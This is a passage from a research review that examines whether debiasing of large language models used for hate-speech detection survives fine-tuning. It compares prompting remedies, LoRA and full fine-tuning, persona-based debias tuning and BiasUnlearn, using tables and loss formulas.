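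Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causation. They recommend correcting the pretrained model, but they did not correct one and then prompt it. They also cite Jin and colleagues' work as evidence that bias in a language model transfers to later tasks, but the UBM results provide little evidence about stereotypes from pretraining.

In one comparison that did involve a change in weights, Mistral and Falcon had almost the same pattern of gender bias before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. This kind of training probably contains little information about the gender of nurses, so it may have had little effect on such associations. A hate-speech dataset full of attacks on Muslims is much more likely to change how a model treats the word "Muslim".

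For other kinds of bias, Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on unambiguous questions from the BBQ benchmark. For religion, the correlation was 0.69 with no examples and 0.82 with three. For age it was at least 0.98, but that figure means little because a correlation across only two groups ("old" and "non-old") is bound to be close to 1 or −1 when answers are consistent across runs.

### Prompts that try to remove bias

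The next table shows overall selection bias on WinoBias for several remedies that leave the model's weights unchanged. The correlation with the unprompted model is in brackets.

| Remedy | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79 (0.98) | 9.88 (0.94) | 28.23 (0.97) |
| Instruction to be fair | 25.83 (0.96) | 11.81 (0.94) | 29.72 (0.98) |
| Asking the model to revise its answer | 29.59 (0.97) | 10.62 (0.95) | 29.58 (0.97) |
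| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.67 (0.69) | 5.98 (0.88) | 17.98 (0.93) |
| Stating the reverse of every stereotype | 18.05 (−0.62) | 28.96 (−0.80) | 15.48 (0.87) |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no remedy consistently reduces bias transfer. That is true of the correlations, but a developer should care more about the size of the bias, which the placeholder method reduced in all three models. With that method, however, Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences fell from 92.8% to 77.1%. Stating reversed stereotypes, such as "all flutists are men", flipped the direction of the bias in Llama 3 70B and almost tripled its size.

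None of this measures false positives in hate-speech detection. A model could assume that every nurse is a woman and still correctly label "I am a gay man" as harmless. Wang and colleagues' comparison of debiasing methods is more relevant. It found that an instruction against stereotypes greatly narrowed the gap in false positives between religions for one small Llama model.

### Light and full fine-tuning compared

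The most common kind of light tuning is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so LoRA adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

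Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on hate speech in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on four subsets of the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, with posts about gender (13,976 posts), race (11,670), religion (6,081) and sexuality (7,297). They trained on 80% of each subset, tested on the rest and used five random seeds. One of their fairness measures was the gap between target groups in false positives or in correctly detected hate, whichever was larger.

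Neither method was consistently fairer. On posts about religion, which method looked fairer could depend on the starting model. Varying the LoRA rank, up to 4,096, had little effect on fairness in any subset.

These results can't show whether debiasing survives light tuning, because neither starting model had been debiased. Every post concerned some group, as in GetFair's tests, so a model that flagged posts about all groups too often would still look fair. Ding and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of unfairness is not evidence of fairness.

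Their experiments outside hate speech suggest that light tuning offers limited protection against bias in new data. When they trained the models on translations full of gender stereotypes, both methods produced strongly biased translators, although Llama-2 was somewhat less biased with LoRA.

They also found that, on one yes-or-no question about who had written a review, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "yes" more than 99% of the time, while the LoRA version answered "no" 99% of the time. This matters for prompted classifiers because a model that prefers the word "yes" whatever the question will appear to find hate in every post it is asked about.

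In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B on harmless replacements for the models' toxic or stereotyped sentences. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful output, but low-rank updates left much of it. The lower the rank, the closer a model's predictions stayed to those of the original model.

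Das and colleagues generally trained each model only once and for a single pass through the data, so their LoRA models may have learned more slowly. This could reconcile their results with those of Ding and colleagues, who found that LoRA learned the tasks as well as full fine-tuning did and had similar effects on fairness. In Das and colleagues' experiments, LoRA learned less from the new data and left more of the old behavior in place.

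If the same holds for a fairness correction, light tuning would protect it mainly when the model learns little from the target data. Even the smallest LoRA update could undo it. With a rank of 1, the update adds

**b** (**a** · **h**)

to a layer's output, where **h** is the layer's input and **a** and **b** are trained lists of numbers. If **a** matches the direction in which the model represents group names and **b** pushes the output towards "hate", this single change restores the shortcut. Freezing the original weights does nothing to prevent it.

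### Debias tuning for hate-speech detection

In *Personalisation or Prejudice?* (ICWSM 2026), Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar used light tuning to correct a hate-speech classifier directly. They were concerned about chatbots that remember where a user lives. They imitated that memory by telling a model to adopt the identity of someone from a given country, then asked it whether a post was hateful.

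Their data came from MetaHate, which combines 36 hate-speech datasets. They used the 24,132 English posts with a known author country, 19,306 for training and 4,826 for testing. They also picked twelve more countries, mostly ones that rank low on human rights or LGBTQ+ rights.

All five models in the study classified posts less well when given a country persona. Llama 3.1 8B missed 32% of hateful posts without a persona and 71% with one. It missed 79% with a Bruneian persona and 54% with a British one. The British figure comes from only 50 hateful posts, because the researchers used that persona only for posts by British authors.

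Translating the posts into the persona country's official language had a smaller effect. Without a persona, translation lowered Llama's macro-F1 from 0.743 to 0.739 and raised Gemma's. Translation errors could explain some of the losses in other models.

To make the labels more consistent, Piot and colleagues classified each training post with and without a persona and averaged the two losses:

loss = (1 + α) × (loss without persona + loss with persona) ÷ 2

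The value of α is above zero only if the model is right without the persona and wrong with it, or if it gives an invalid answer. Suppose the two losses are 0.2 and 1.8, so their average is 1. If the persona changes a correct label into a wrong one and α is 0.5, the loss rises to 1.5. The penalty therefore gives more weight to posts with inconsistent answers, but it doesn't directly compare the two answers.

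Three models were tuned with LoRA, using personas from Afghanistan, Brunei, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. One version used English posts, and a multilingual version used the four countries' languages. The table shows macro-F1, where higher is better.

| Model and test prompt | Before tuning | English tuning | Multilingual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 0.627 | 0.717 | 0.732 |
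| Llama 3.1, persona and translated post | 0.599 | 0.718 | 0.741 |
| Mistral Nemo, no persona | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.791 |
| Mistral Nemo, persona | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.726 |
| Phi-4-mini, persona | 0.596 | 0.599 | 0.596 |

Tuning clearly helped Llama, which had the most room for improvement, and barely changed the other two models. But Piot and colleagues didn't tune a model on the same posts without the penalty, and Llama also improved without a persona, so ordinary training on the 19,306 labelled posts may account for much of its gain.

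Tuning also improved detection for some countries outside the tuning set. For Nigerian and Ugandan personas, the share of hateful posts that Llama missed fell from about 62% to 25%. It still missed roughly two thirds for Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia. Piot and colleagues suggest that Llama had difficulty with Spanish because the tuning data contained none. But its miss rates for Cuban and Nicaraguan personas were just as high on English posts, so language is probably not the main cause.

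All the test posts came from the same collection as the training posts, and the researchers did no later fine-tuning. The experiment also measured missed hate by persona country, while this report is mainly about harmless posts that mention a group. The missed-hate figures are themselves uncertain, because when the researchers read a sample of posts that the tuned models had missed, they doubted the original label in 74% of cases, including the label for "I hate racist people very much."

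### Moving a correction from one model to another

A developer could also store a correction separately and add it to another model. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested this with stereotypes. Its method, BiasUnlearn, trains LoRA weights to make stereotyped sentences less likely, keep anti-stereotyped ones likely, and leave predictions on unrelated text unchanged.

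For the first goal, let *p*₀ be the probability that the original model gives a stereotyped continuation and *p* the current probability. In its simplest form, the loss is

2 log(1 + *p* / *p*₀)

This is 1.39 at the start, when the two are equal, and 0.81 once training has halved the probability. It flattens out near zero, so training stops lowering the stereotype's probability once it is very low. A cruder method that keeps lowering it can ruin the model's language. If a type of bias starts to reverse, BiasUnlearn swaps the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences for that type.

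The researchers trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another. They corrected the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then added the same LoRA weights to the instruction-tuned versions. The ideal stereotype score is 50.

| Instruction-tuned model | No debiasing | Debiased directly | Correction taken from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, stereotype score | 65.23 | 49.18 | 53.61 |
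| Mistral 7B, coherence | 89.92 | 89.03 | 89.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype score | 66.04 | 48.42 | 50.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, coherence | 91.06 | 91.03 | 89.82 |

The transferred correction removed about three quarters of Mistral's excess preference for stereotypes and 95% of Llama's, with little loss of coherence. A correction made for one version of a model can therefore work in another version whose weights have changed.

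The study doesn't show that a correction survives fine-tuning. Unlike in UBM, the researchers added the correction after instruction tuning had finished, so instruction tuning could not have erased it. They predicted that a debiased base model would stay fair after fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

Their order could suit hate-speech detection. A publisher could release the weight changes from debiasing, and a developer could add them after fine-tuning on new posts. But the developer would have trained the classification layer with an encoder that lacked those changes, so adding them might reduce accuracy.

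### What is missing for hate speech

Two other studies come close to testing whether a correction survives in a fine-tuned language model. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) examines whether reducing stereotypes in large language models makes later decisions about employment, income and credit fairer. One remedy, asking the model to reconsider its answer, gave low or unstable accuracy without fine-tuning, so the researchers applied it after fine-tuning. The study therefore does not test whether the remedy would survive fine-tuning.

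Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, debias BERT models during fine-tuning, out of concern that fine-tuning can amplify biases in the new data. They use distributionally robust optimization, which trains for unfavorable mixes of data as well as the average one, and report a significant reduction in bias with little loss of performance. Like direct debiasing, this method requires the developer to act during the later fine-tuning.

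None of the studies in this section tested whether debiasing a large language model for hate-speech detection survives a second round of training. Such a test would involve reducing the model's false positives on one hate-speech dataset, fine-tuning it on another without debiasing, and measuring its false positives again. It would need a comparison model trained on both datasets without debiasing, and it would need to try both LoRA and full fine-tuning in the second round. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models would also need similar accuracy on the second dataset. Otherwise, LoRA could appear to preserve fairness only because the LoRA model had learned less about the new task.
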